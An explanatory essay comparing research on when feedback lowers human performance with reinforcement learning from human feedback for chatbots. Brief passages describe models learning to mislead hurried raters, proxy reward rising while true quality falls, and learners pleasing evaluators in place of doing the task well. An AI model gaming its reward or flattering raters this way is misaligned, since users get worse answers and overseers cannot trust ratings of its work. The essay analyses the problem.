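# When Human Feedback Makes Learners Worse, and What It Implies for AI Training

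## Feedback to people and feedback to models

Feedback is information that a learner receives about how well they have done a task, such as a teacher's grade, a manager's appraisal or a coach's correction. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), the management scholars Avraham Kluger and Angelo DeNisi reviewed the experiments and found that feedback raised performance on average but lowered it in more than a third of the cases. Psychologists had treated the benefits of feedback as settled for much of the twentieth century.

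AI developers also use feedback to train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a chatbot's answers and pick the better one, and their choices partly shape how the chatbot responds. Since feedback can make people perform worse, it's worth asking whether human feedback can do the same to models, and if so, whether the causes are similar. The second question needs a separate answer because a model might get worse for reasons that don't apply to people.

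### What counts as feedback, and what counts as worse

Kluger and DeNisi study feedback interventions, in which an outside agent deliberately tells a learner something about how they performed a task. *Feedback Interventions*, which they published two years after the review, defines this more plainly as giving people "some information regarding their task performance". Typing is one of their examples. Telling a typist her speed, which is a result, is a feedback intervention, and so is telling her that she does not use her thumb, which is part of how she works.

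The definition excludes what people notice about their own performance, as when a typist spots a misspelling on her screen. It also excludes feedback they seek out themselves and remarks about matters other than the task, such as whether their colleagues like them. People in a "no feedback" group can often still see for themselves how they are doing, so the harmful cases do not suggest that people would do better knowing nothing about their results.

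"Lowered performance" also needs defining. When Kluger and DeNisi write that feedback reduced performance, they mean that people did worse than they would have with no feedback. This is different from doing worse than before, and either can be true without the other. Suppose a group of typists average 40 words a minute. A coach picks half of them at random and comments on their typing for a week, while the rest practise alone. At the end, the coached half average 44 words a minute and the others 46. The coached typists got faster, but the coaching lowered their performance by two words a minute, because they would probably have reached 46 without it.

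A difference of two words a minute is hard to compare with three extra mistakes on an arithmetic test. Researchers therefore divide the difference between the groups by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals spread around their group's average. If typing speeds in the example have a standard deviation of 5, the effect size, written d, is (44 − 46) / 5 = −0.4. The minus sign means that feedback lowered performance. If speeds follow a bell curve, the average coached typist would be faster than only about 34% of the uncoached ones, compared with 50% if coaching had no effect.

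A common scale lets researchers combine experiments. In a meta-analysis, they collect studies of one question, convert each result to an effect size and compute an average, usually giving larger studies more weight because chance affects their results less. They also look at how much the results vary and whether some feature of the feedback, the task or the situation, called a moderator, goes with larger or smaller effects. Each of Kluger and DeNisi's 607 "cases" is a comparison between people who received feedback and people who did not.

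### Practice and learning

Measuring performance at the wrong time can also be misleading. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as relatively permanent changes that support later recall and use in new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during or just after practice, and it varies with fatigue, prompting and many other factors.

Short-term performance and long-term learning can move in opposite directions. In an experiment by Roediger and Karpicke that Soderstrom and Bjork review, people read short passages on subjects such as the sun and sea otters. Some then reread the passage, while others had to recall it without feedback. The rereaders remembered more after five minutes, but the people who had tested themselves remembered more after two days and after a week, even though recall had re-exposed them to only about 70% of the passage.

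Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, argued that frequent feedback produces the same kind of reversal. In their main example, people practiced completing an arm movement in a set time. One group was told its timing error after every attempt, while other groups saw a graph of their errors only after every five or every fifteen attempts. The every-attempt group was the most accurate during practice, but the fifteen-attempt group was the most accurate two days later, when no one received feedback. Schmidt and Bjork suggest that constant feedback may become part of the task, so that performance suffers when it stops, or that it may keep people from learning to detect their own errors.

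This became a textbook principle, but the evidence for it is weaker than that status suggests. McKay, Hussien and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of reduced relative feedback frequency effect on motor learning and performance*, pooled 61 papers with 2,228 participants and found that giving feedback less often had no significant effect on performance during practice, on an immediate test or on a delayed test. Most of the studies were far too small to detect an effect of plausible size. A pre-registered analysis of 37 studies, *Meta-analysis of reduced feedback frequency experiments fails to detect significant change*, estimated the benefit of less frequent feedback at 0.06 standard deviations soon after practice and 0.21 after a delay. Schmidt and Bjork would predict a larger benefit after a delay, but the difference between the two estimates was not statistically significant (p = .47).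 The arm-movement result may therefore not generalise. The distinction between practice and learning does not depend on it, since the experiments on rereading and recall involve no feedback.

The distinction matters for anyone who trains others. Instructors watch practice but seldom see what their students can do months later. Schmidt and Bjork note that instructors' superiors may also judge them by how trainees perform during the course. Asking the trainees doesn't guard against this problem. In a study of keyboard training that Schmidt and Bjork cite, people most liked the practice schedules that taught them least.

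### How RLHF works

RLHF begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. Given a prompt, the model builds an answer piece by piece, assigning a probability to each possible next piece and drawing one. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule, usually probabilistic, that a system uses to choose its next action or response. A chatbot's policy depends on its parameters, the many adjustable numbers inside the network, which training changes.

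First, developers sample answers from the current policy, typically two per prompt, and ask people which they prefer. Developers can choose the pairs deliberately rather than at random. In the original method, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained several predictors of human preference and showed people the pairs on which the predictors disagreed most, as *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) explains.

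The second step exists because people are slow and expensive. Training needs a score for every answer that the model tries out, so developers build a substitute for the human judge, a reason that *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives in its account of the method. The substitute is the reward model, usually itself a language model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, and developers adjust it until its numbers predict the choices people made. The standard formula for the link between scores and choices, which Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, also use, is the Bradley–Terry model:

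$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(R(B) - R(A))}$$

Here R(A) and R(B) are the rewards for two answers to the same prompt. If the rewards are equal, each answer has an even chance of winning. A lead of one point gives answer A a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. Only the difference counts, so a reward of 2 means that an answer is more likely to win than one with a reward of 1, not that it is good.

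In the third step the policy answers further prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable and low-scoring ones less. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so that the quantity the algorithm raises for an answer y to a prompt x is

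$$R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to the answer and π with the subscript "start" is the policy before this training. If an answer has become ten times as probable as it was at the start, the penalty is about 2.3 times β. Developers choose β, and a small value lets training carry the policy a long way from where it began.

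That movement is the reason for a fourth step. The reward model was trained on people's judgements of the old policy's answers in step one. As training changes the policy's answers, the reward model has to score material unlike anything in its training data. Developers can respond by collecting new judgements of the latest policy's answers, retraining the reward model and training the policy again. Wolf and colleagues call this iterated RLHF. In each round developers have to decide, for instance, whether to keep the old comparisons in the data and whether to continue from the latest policy or return to the original one.

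*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which relies on one fixed collection of preferences, from online RLHF, in which people continue to give judgements during training. Evaluators can change their judgements in response to changes in the model only in online RLHF.

RLHF is also only one part of how developers now turn a raw language model into an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes it alongside training on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In the last of these, a program checks the result, as is possible for many math and coding problems, so no person has to judge each answer. The comparison with human learners therefore applies mainly to the stage that trains on human preferences.

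### What the reward stands for

Lambert describes the reward signal in RLHF as "at best a proxy objective". A proxy reward is the score that training maximises in place of the quality it stands for. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: true quality, human rating and proxy reward. For a model that answers questions about a long story, the true quality is whether its answers are correct. Several careful readers with no time limit could establish this, but that would be too expensive for routine training. The human rating is what one person concludes in a few minutes, and a person in a hurry can miss a subtle error or give credit for a confident tone. The proxy reward is the reward model's prediction of that rating, and it is the only one of the three that training maximises.

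The reward model may mispredict which answer people would choose, and people may choose the worse answer. Collecting more comparisons from the same hurried raters helps with the first problem but not the second. Either problem could in principle lead to overoptimisation, where the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

### Two kinds of learner

The effect of feedback on a person depends on how they respond to it. According to Kluger and DeNisi, people compare feedback with a goal or standard and act to close the gap, but their attention is limited, and only the gaps they attend to affect their behaviour. A typist who is told she is slow may try harder. She may also decide that 40 words a minute is fast enough for her job, conclude that the coach's judgment is poor, or brood about what kind of typist she is.

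Standard RLHF has no equivalent of those steps. The rater's choice becomes training data for the reward model, and an algorithm uses the reward model's scores to change the policy's parameters. The policy's answers affect which changes follow, but it cannot reject a change at any stage. Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Edward Thorndike held that people work in roughly this way. His law of effect treated favourable feedback as reinforcement, which strengthens right behaviour, and unfavourable feedback as punishment, which weakens wrong behaviour, so both ought to help. Kluger and DeNisi reject the law as too broad to explain the mixed results in people, but it describes much better what a reinforcement learning algorithm does to a policy.

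A rater's choice between two answers also gives less information than a coach's remark. It records which answer the rater preferred but not why, whereas the typist who is told about her thumb knows what to change. A user who tells a chatbot mid-conversation that its answer is wrong is acting more like the coach. This is feedback in the everyday sense but not RLHF, because the remark becomes part of the text the model responds to and doesn't change the model's parameters.

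"Worse" also means something slightly different for models. With or without feedback, people improve with practice, tire and forget, so an experiment on feedback needs a separate group that gets none. A saved copy of a model doesn't change, so developers can run the policy from before a round of RLHF on the same prompts a year later. For that round, "worse than before" and "worse than with no feedback" mean the same thing. A delayed test of the kind psychologists use would also add little, because parameters don't fade over two days. A model still needs a test independent of the score that training raises, such as fresh prompts with known answers or review by experts with enough time to check.

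## Meta-analyses: how often feedback lowers performance

Much of psychologists' confidence in feedback came from one review. In 1956 R. B. Ammons surveyed fifty years of research on feedback, then called knowledge of results, and concluded that it increases both learning and motivation. Kluger and DeNisi reexamined the review and found its evidence weaker than it appeared. For instance, Sidney Pressey had studied a mechanical device that immediately told students whether their multiple-choice answers were right. Ammons reported that the device improved learning but omitted the few cases where it reduced learning, such as Russian vocabulary. He also treated people's liking for feedback as a sign that it improved their performance, and he left out several studies that contradicted him, although contrary results dated back to 1906. Three decades after his review, Pritchard and colleagues still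 described the benefit of feedback as "one of the most accepted principles in psychology".

A reviewer who summarizes studies in prose can leave out an unwelcome result without noticing. This is harder in a meta-analysis, because its inclusion rules apply to every study, whatever the result.

### Three thousand papers, 131 usable

For *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, Kluger and DeNisi considered about 3,000 papers but could use only 131, mainly because most studies had no group that went without feedback. An experiment that compares praise with criticism can show which works better, but not whether either works better than no feedback. Studies that only measure one group before and after feedback lack the same comparison. Kluger and DeNisi also dropped studies that mixed feedback with another treatment, did not measure performance, or reported too little to calculate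 an effect size.

The 131 papers yielded 607 effect sizes from 12,652 participants. The average effect was 0.41 in favour of feedback. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who received feedback did better than about 66% of the people who did not. But more than 38% of the effects were below zero.

### Could chance explain the negative effects?

Even if feedback always helped, some experiments would show a negative effect, because the group that receives feedback may by chance contain slower or more tired people. The sampling variance measures how much an effect size would vary if researchers repeated the same experiment with new participants. In Kluger and DeNisi's data it was about 0.09, roughly what two groups of 23 people would give. A measured effect therefore typically differed from the true one by about 0.3, the square root of that variance.

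Suppose that feedback has a single true effect of 0.41 everywhere, and that measured effects scatter around it in a bell curve. The share that falls below zero is then

$$P(d<0)=\Phi\left(\frac{0-0.41}{\sqrt{0.09}}\right)=\Phi(-1.37)\approx 0.09$$

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Chance alone would make about 9% of the effects negative, or some 52 out of 607. Kluger and DeNisi found more than 230.

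Some of the experiments were smaller than average, and small experiments give misleading results more often. But even if every comparison had only five people in each group, the expected share of effects below zero would be about 26%. Many of the effects also came from the same experiments, so a control group that happens to score unusually well can push several of them below zero together. This makes the total number of negative effects less predictable but doesn't raise their expected share.

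The effects actually varied far more than this. Their variance was 0.97, over ten times the sampling variance, and putting 0.97 into the formula in place of 0.09 gives

$$P(d<0)=\Phi\left(\frac{0-0.41}{\sqrt{0.97}}\right)=\Phi(-0.42)\approx 0.34$$

This is close to the 38% that Kluger and DeNisi counted. The two figures can differ because real effects don't follow a perfect bell curve, and because the mean and variance are weighted by sample size but the count isn't.

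Subtracting the sampling variance from the total variance leaves 0.88, which reflects real differences between comparisons. If the true effects are also normally distributed, about 33% of them are below zero. On this estimate, sampling error explains only a small part of the negative results.

The estimate depends on the assumption that true effects follow a bell curve, though, and showing that they vary doesn't quite prove that any are harmful. Suppose feedback made no difference in three quarters of the comparisons. Half of those would still come out negative by chance, so about 38% of all comparisons would be negative even if feedback never lowered performance. But for the overall average to reach 0.41, feedback in the remaining quarter would have to raise performance by about 1.6 standard deviations, enough to put the average recipient ahead of 95% of the people who got none. Gains that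 large are unusual, so it's more plausible that feedback did some harm, often made little difference and sometimes helped a lot. Still, a count of negative effects doesn't show which of them are real. Experiments in which researchers predicted harm and then found it are better evidence of that.

### The helplessness experiments

Ninety-one of the 607 effects in the meta-analysis came from work by the psychologist Mario Mikulincer on learned helplessness, the tendency to give up after failures one could not have prevented. In a typical experiment, people work on unsolvable problems, hear that they have failed, and then take a test. Few teachers or managers give feedback like that, so a reader could reasonably suspect that one researcher's unusual method had produced much of the headline figure.

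Leaving out all 91 of Mikulincer's effects lowers the negative share from 38% to 33%. This implies that about 60 of them, or two thirds, were negative, so the suspicion has some basis. But most of the negative effects came from other people's experiments. After all of Kluger and DeNisi's exclusions, the negative share was 32%.

Seventeen effects came from time-series studies, which follow the same people through periods with and without feedback, and all 17 were positive. It's hard to know how much weight to give this result, because feedback may work especially well in the settings where researchers use this design. The gains could also come from practice, unless performance falls again when the feedback stops. Excluding these studies would by itself slightly raise the share of negative effects.

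### What "more than a third" counts

Each effect in the meta-analysis is a difference between two group averages, so the result doesn't show that feedback harms a third of people. Whether an experiment's effect was positive or negative, feedback may have helped some individuals and harmed others. The experiment can't identify these people, because nobody was in both groups.

The chance that a particular remark from a teacher or manager will do damage could be higher or lower than a third. Researchers chose the tasks and the feedback, often to test a theory, and did not try to sample what people hear in schools and offices. The one-third figure also counts every effect equally, so a paper with ten comparisons has ten times the weight of a paper with one, and an effect of −0.02, which nobody would notice in practice, counts the same as an effect of −1.

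The figure does undermine the assumption that feedback will help. Kluger and DeNisi advised practitioners to test whether their own feedback works before relying on it.

### Feedback to students

The largest later synthesis found a lower share of negative effects. Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020), in *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, collected 994 effects from 435 studies of feedback in education, with about 61,000 participants, and found that 17% of the 994 were negative. The average effect was 0.55, which fell to 0.48 after they removed 35 extreme values.

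Some of those extreme values look like mistakes. The largest came from Standley's earlier meta-analysis of music as a reward, which included five effects above 5 and two above 10 in educational settings. Standley obtained four effect sizes, ranging from 1.74 to 11.98, from a study of four groups of 20 students that reported no standard deviations. Wisniewski and colleagues could not work out how Standley got these values, and Standley did not reply when they asked.

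The difference between 17% and 38% does not show that feedback became safer between 1996 and 2020. Half of the effects in the later dataset come from studies published by 1985, and only 15% from the most recent fifteen years. The two datasets also overlap. Wisniewski and colleagues took their studies from 32 existing meta-analyses, including Kluger and DeNisi's, from which they kept only the educational experiments.

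Different inclusion rules explain part of the gap. Unlike Kluger and DeNisi, Wisniewski and colleagues included studies that compare students before and after feedback, with no control group. About a quarter of their effects come from such studies, in which anything students would have learned anyway counts as a benefit of feedback. With extreme values removed, the average effect was 0.63 in these studies and 0.42 in studies with a control group. The second figure is almost the same as Kluger and DeNisi's 0.41. The 17% covers both designs, so it probably understates how often feedback does worse than no feedback.

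The effect also depends on the kind of feedback. Wisniewski and colleagues found an average effect of only 0.24 for rewards and punishments, which tell students little about the task. Feedback on whether an answer was right, usually given with the correct answer, had an average effect of 0.46. The average rose to 0.99 when feedback also helped students monitor their own attention, emotions or motivation, although that average comes from only 42 effects. When the outcome was motivation rather than achievement, 21% of the effects were negative, and 86% of the interventions that produced them were rewards or punishments. A set of studies with more detailed explanations and less feedback that only judges the work should therefore contain fewer negative effects, even if the effect of each type of feedback is the same.

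Feedback can lower performance in some settings even when its average effect is large. *Effects of AI-based real-time feedback on students' motor-skill performance in physical education* pools 11 effects from studies of AI systems that watch human students move and correct them as they go. After the removal of a retracted article, the average effect is 1.48 standard deviations, more than three times Kluger and DeNisi's. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the true effect in a new, similar study would fall, runs from −1.04 to 4.00. The standard deviation of the true effects is about 1.23, so if they follow a bell curve, roughly 11% are below zero. That percentage is very rough because there are only 11 studies. All of them tested students straight after the training, and none of the pooled results measured whether students kept the skill or could use it elsewhere.

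### Feedback to doctors

Some of the best-controlled evidence comes from medicine, where the usual method is audit and feedback. Someone measures how often doctors follow a recommended practice, such as prescribing a particular drug, and shows them the result. Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues reviewed 292 randomised trials of this method in *Audit and feedback* (2025) for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health research. The newest edition, from 2026, reports the same main figures, and both editions analyse evidence up to June 2020.

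In 177 of the trials, researchers compared audit and feedback with a control group on 558 yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient received the right treatment. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points. If doctors in a control group followed the recommendation for 50% of their patients, a typical feedback group would do so for 52.7%. The middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter showed either no gain or a loss. A pooled estimate that weights the trials by size is higher, at 6.2 points, because some trials found large gains.

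Feedback can lower performance substantially. The 2006 edition of *Audit and feedback* covered 118 studies, and the changes it reported in compliance with the desired practice ranged from a fall of 16 percentage points to a rise of 70.

These figures combine the effect of feedback with the effects of other interventions, which Kluger and DeNisi tried to exclude. Clinicians also received education in 56% of the trial groups and reminders in 15%. Ivers and colleagues found that trials with more of these additions reported larger gains. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the additions, which could also hide a harmful effect of the feedback itself. The reviewers also judged 39% of the trials to be at high risk of bias.

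Trials in which doctors received feedback repeatedly had smaller effects than trials in which they received it once, contrary to the reviewers' expectations. This is weak evidence that repetition does harm, because researchers chose the number of rounds rather than assigning it at random, and those who chose several may have been tackling harder problems. Still, the result counts against the idea that more rounds must be better.

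*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* covers attempts to reduce low-value care, meaning tests and treatments that do patients little good. Across six trials with a median follow-up of a year, audit and feedback cut the odds of such care by about 18% (odds ratio 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.67 to 1.00). The prediction interval is 0.48 to 1.40, so in a new setting the odds might fall by half or rise by 40%. The variance between the trials' true effects is about 0.03 on the log odds scale. If these effects follow a bell curve, feedback would increase low-value care in about 13% of settings. Six trials are too few to estimate that percentage precisely, and the reviewers rated the evidence as low in certainty.

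### Feedback at work

Many companies use multisource feedback, in which an employee's boss, colleagues and subordinates rate the employee, who then sees the results. *Does Performance Improve Following Multisource Feedback?* (Smither, London and Reilly, 2005) pooled 24 studies that followed employees over time and found that ratings generally improved only a little. Baldwin (2012) tracked 5,128 people through four rounds of feedback over three years and found substantially weaker improvement than the 2005 meta-analysis had.

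A small average gain might hide many losses, but studies of this kind can't show how many, because they mostly compare a person's later ratings with earlier ones rather than with the ratings of similar people who received no feedback. Baldwin found that novices and people who began with poor ratings improved fastest. Novices would probably improve with experience anyway. People with very low first ratings also tend to score higher the next time, because bad luck contributed to the first score and is unlikely to repeat. For the same reason, people with very high first ratings tend to slip, and their decline could be mistaken for harm from feedback.

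The outcome is a human judgement. If colleagues become stricter from one year to the next, an employee's work can improve while their ratings stay flat. Tests with fixed answers, which are common in the education studies, avoid this problem.

### Unpublished results

Every share of negative effects reported so far depends on which results the meta-analysts could find. If journals tend to reject experiments in which feedback did nothing or made people perform worse, a meta-analysis of published work will find too few negative effects.

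Reviewers check for missing studies with a funnel plot, a graph of each study's effect against its size. Small studies should scatter widely around the average and large ones narrowly, forming a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with disappointing results are missing, the funnel has a gap on one side. Wisniewski and colleagues found that the plot was clearly lopsided for effects from journal articles but not significantly so for those from dissertations, which universities keep whatever the results. The average effect was also lower in dissertations (0.36) than in journal articles (0.49). They concluded that low or negative effects seem less likely to be published.

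With only 116 effects from dissertations, compared with 843 from journals, a similar distortion among the dissertations would have been harder to detect. Small studies may also find larger effects for reasons other than publication bias. For example, a researcher with twenty students can give each of them better feedback than a school system can give to thousands. But the lower average in dissertations also suggests publication bias, and it doesn't depend on the funnel plot. When Wisniewski and colleagues recalculated their overall average with a method that gives large studies much more influence, it came to 0.41.

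The direction of publication bias is less obvious for Kluger and DeNisi's 38%. Editors who believed that feedback helps may have rejected experiments in which it failed, which would make 38% too low. Helplessness researchers, however, expected failure feedback to harm performance. If experiments that found no harm went unpublished, the negative share among helplessness studies is too high. The 33% that remains without Mikulincer's effects is less exposed to this second bias, though other researchers in the set may also have been looking for harm.

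## Experiments on attention: why feedback can harm a human learner

Kluger and DeNisi explain harmful feedback by what it makes people think about. A person who has just heard how they did is probably no longer thinking about what occupied them a moment earlier, and the new subject may help the work or get in its way. In *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* they developed this idea into a preliminary account, feedback intervention theory, which makes five assumptions:

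1. People regulate their behaviour by comparing feedback with a goal or standard.
2. Goals and standards form a hierarchy, in which broad goals govern narrower ones.
3. Attention is limited, and only the gaps that people attend to affect what they do.
4. Attention normally rests near the middle of the hierarchy.
5. Feedback moves attention, and so changes behaviour.

The idea that people act to close gaps comes from control theory, which treats a person somewhat like a thermostat that compares a room's temperature with a setting. Kluger and DeNisi added the claim that feedback determines which of their many gaps people pay attention to.

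Goals about the self, such as being competent or having other people's respect, are at the top of the hierarchy, the task as a whole is in the middle, and its details are at the bottom. In *The influence of feedback interventions on attention to task-motivation and meta-task processes*, Jean-Anne Schmidt (1998) gives the example of a secretary whose boss tells her that she types more slowly than the company requires. At first she may try to type faster, which keeps her attention on the task. If that fails, she may start to wonder whether she is really a hard worker, and her attention moves to herself.

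People who learn that they fall short of a standard can close the gap in four ways. They can change their behaviour, change the standard, abandon it, or reject the feedback. Only changing their behaviour can improve their performance, and even then, trying harder achieves little if their method is bad. Kluger and DeNisi think people are more likely to try harder when the goal is clear, they are committed to it and they expect to succeed eventually. Hattie and Timperley (2007), in *The Power of Feedback*, add that students sometimes combine a goal with so many others that they can always point to one they have met.

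### Grades, praise and repeated failure

Kluger and DeNisi expect attention to the self to use up mental capacity that the task needs and to bring emotions that can interfere with the work. Both effects should matter more on hard tasks. On easy ones, attention to the self might even help, just as an audience tends to improve people's performance on tasks they find easy and worsen it on tasks they find difficult.

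School grades are an everyday case, because they often show pupils how they rank. *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (Butler, 1988) compared grades with comments in 12 classes of Israeli fifth- and sixth-graders. In the first session, the children built words from a set of letters and thought up uses for objects, without expecting any evaluation. Two days later, four classes got their work back with grades from 40 to 99 that showed how each child had done relative to the others, four with a one-sentence comment, and four with both. A typical comment was that the child had thought of quite a few correct words and could perhaps think of more long ones. The children then did new tasks, expecting the same kind of feedback. Three hours later they received it and did a final set, which they knew nobody would evaluate.

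Butler analysed the results of 132 children from the top and bottom quarters of their classes. The word task gave one point for a short word and two for a long one, and a pilot study had shown that the first and last versions were equally difficult. These were the average scores:

| Feedback | High achievers, first session | High achievers, last session | Low achievers, first session | Low achievers, last session |
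|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 18.8 | 24.3 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Grades | 19.6 | 16.5 | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| Both | 19.6 | 11.8 | 9.6 | 5.8 |

By the last session, high achievers who received comments were nearly one standard deviation ahead of those who received grades. Scores on the uses task also rose with comments and fell in both groups that received grades.

Children who received both a grade and comments did even worse on the word task than children who received only a grade. They got the same comments as the comments-only group, so if comments helped by telling children what to improve, they should have gained too. The grade seems to have changed what children did with the comments.

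Distraction may not be the whole reason scores fell. In the middle session, when high achievers in the grades group expected another grade, they averaged 25.0 on the word task, close to the 25.4 averaged by those who expected comments. Their scores fell only when they expected no further grade. Butler had predicted this because she thought children who want to prove their ability lose interest in a task that can't prove it. The drop looks more like a loss of motivation than distraction by thoughts about themselves.

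Butler's experiment has no group without feedback, so it can't show that grades are worse than no feedback. It also assigned whole classes to each condition but analysed the children individually. If classmates resemble each other, this makes the result look more certain than it is. The earlier *Effects of No Feedback, Task-Related Comments, and Grades on Intrinsic Motivation* (Butler and Nisan, 1986) did include a no-feedback group, among 261 sixth-graders in nine classes. About 27% of the graded pupils said they had tried in order to avoid doing badly, compared with about 9% of those given comments and 10% of those given no feedback. These are self-reports, but they suggest that grades made more pupils worry about doing badly.

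Psychologists also disagree about why grades do harm. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan had argued in their cognitive evaluation theory that rewards reduce interest when people experience them as controlling, but not when they convey good news about competence. In 1987, Butler interpreted a similar experiment as evidence about attention to the self. Ryan and Deci (1989) responded in *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation*, calling her data "very interesting" but objecting that she had misrepresented their theory. A grade can make a child feel both ranked and controlled, so an experiment that compares grades with comments doesn't show which feeling causes the harm.

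Praise can also lower performance. Baumeister, Hutton and Cairns (1990), in *Negative Effects of Praise on Skilled Performance*, found that people did worse on skilled tasks after an experimenter praised them, but better on a task that depended mainly on effort. This fits Kluger and DeNisi's theory fairly well. Someone who wants to live up to a compliment will try harder, which is enough when the task only needs effort, but thinking about the compliment takes attention away from a task that needs skill.

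In *Reactance and Helplessness Following Exposure to Unsolvable Problems*, Mikulincer (1988) gave people no, one or four unsolvable problems before a test. After one failure, people who habitually blame themselves for bad outcomes did better than people who blame circumstances, but after four they did worse. A single failure seems to have made the self-blamers try harder, and repeated failure seems to have convinced them that trying was pointless. Hattie and Timperley cite Mikulincer's work as evidence that people may close the gap between their performance and a goal by abandoning the goal, and that people who do this often stop pursuing later goals too.

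### Thinking too much about the details

Paying attention to the details of a task helps someone who is still learning it, but can disrupt an expert, who performs many of the steps automatically. In *When Paying Attention Becomes Counterproductive* (2002), Beilock, Carr and colleagues asked soccer players to dribble a ball through a line of cones while either keeping track of which side of the foot had last touched the ball or listening for a particular word. Experienced players using their stronger foot did better when listening for the word. Novices did better when attending to the foot, as did experienced players using their weaker foot.

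The players in this experiment received an instruction rather than feedback. But a coach who tells a fast typist that she does not use her thumb could have the same effect, at least for a while. The comment will help her overall only if the new technique improves her typing enough to make up for the disruption.

Feedback can also lead people to change a method that was already as good as it could be. Psychologists have studied this with prediction tasks, in which people estimate an outcome from several cues, such as a student's later grades from test scores. The cues predict the outcome only partly, so even someone who weighs them perfectly will often be wrong. Hammond, Summers and Deane reported in *Negative Effects of Outcome-Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning* (1973) that telling people the outcomes could lower their accuracy. An error may come from weighing the cues badly or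 only from chance, and people can't tell which from a single case.

A simpler example shows the cost of responding to chance. Suppose that a shop's daily sales average 50 and vary randomly around that average with a standard deviation of 10. A manager who predicts 50 every day will have errors with a standard deviation of 10, and no one can do better. Another manager takes every error as a sign that her forecast was wrong and moves it some fraction a of the way towards the latest figure. In the long run, her errors have a standard deviation of

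$$10\sqrt{\frac{2}{2-a}}$$

If she moves halfway each time, this is about 11.5. If she moves all the way, using each day's sales as her forecast for the next, it is about 14.1. Her forecasts are worse than the first manager's even though she works harder.

A manager who starts by predicting 30 still can't ignore the outcomes, because she needs them to find out that she is wrong. Small adjustments add little to her errors, which have a standard deviation of about 10.3 when a = 0.1. Learners also benefit from knowing how well each cue predicts the outcome. *Effects of Cognitive Feedback on Performance* (1989), a review by Balzer, Doherty and O'Connor, found this information more useful than the outcomes alone.

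### Depending on the feedback

Feedback may also help people while they receive it but leave them less able to work without it. In *Prompting, feedback and error correction in the design of a scenario machine*, Carroll and Kay (1988) taught beginners to use a word processor through simplified versions of the program that gave different amounts of guidance. Kluger and DeNisi cite this work as evidence that feedback can improve performance in training while worsening transfer, which is performance on a task people have not practised. If a program always tells learners how to correct a mistake, they can finish every exercise without working out what went wrong.

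Movement researchers developed the same idea into the guidance hypothesis. In *Knowledge of Results and Motor Learning*, Salmoni, Schmidt and Walter (1984) argued that feedback guides a learner towards the right movement, but that learners come to depend on it when it is constant. Schmidt and Bjork's arm-movement experiment fits the hypothesis, but the studies McKay and colleagues pooled do not support it, so there is little evidence that frequent feedback generally makes people dependent on it.

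Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback had an average effect of 0.32 when people received it many times and 0.39 when they received it few times. This comparison doesn't help much in testing the guidance hypothesis, which concerns what happens after the feedback stops.

People can also come to depend on approval. Kluger and DeNisi remark that feedback may teach people to seek positive feedback instead of better performance. A typist whose coach praises her whenever she types quickly might speed up when the coach is nearby, practise on easy texts and leave her errors uncorrected. In terms of the theory, she has replaced the standard of typing well with that of pleasing her coach, and she may meet the new standard very well. The danger is greatest when the evaluator sees only part of the work, as people who rate language models' answers do. Butler's high achievers may have depended on approval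 in the same way, since they kept up their scores only while they expected a grade.

### Comparing kinds of feedback

Each of these experiments shows that one kind of feedback can do harm in one setting. To find out whether attention explains the wider pattern, Kluger and DeNisi compared the average effect of feedback that had some feature with the average effect of feedback that lacked it. Hattie and Timperley reproduce many of the results. The number of effects behind each average is in brackets:

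| Feature | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tells people how they have changed since earlier attempts | 0.55 (50) | 0.28 (380) |
| Gives the correct solution | 0.43 (114) | 0.25 (197) |
| Comes from a computer | 0.41 (87) | 0.23 (337) |
| Contains praise | 0.09 (80) | 0.34 (358) |
| Is discouraging | −0.14 (49) | 0.33 (388) |
| Threatens self-esteem (much or little) | 0.08 (102) | 0.47 (170) |
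| Concerns a complex task (or a simple one) | 0.03 (107) | 0.55 (114) |

The pattern largely matches the theory's predictions. Progress reports and correct solutions keep attention on the task or its details, and both are associated with larger gains. Praise, discouragement and threats to self-esteem turn attention to the self, and feedback that contains them helps little or does harm. Praise and discouragement are both associated with lower effects, though most people would expect their effects to be opposite.

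The evidence is stronger for some of these differences than for others. If the effects here vary as much as in the full meta-analysis, where their variance was 0.97, an average of 49 effects has a standard error of √(0.97/49), or about 0.14. The average for discouraging feedback is one standard error below zero, so the true average could be zero. But it is about three standard errors below the average for other feedback. The averages for complex and simple tasks differ by almost four standard errors. The differences for progress reports, correct solutions and computers are all less than two standard errors, so chance could plausibly explain any one of them. These figures are approximate, partly because several effects often come from the same experiment.

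Researchers did not assign these features at random either. Experiments with discouraging feedback may also use harder tasks, for instance, so it's difficult to know whether the feedback or the task lowered performance. Experiments like Butler's and Baumeister's avoid this problem by giving similar people the same task with different feedback.

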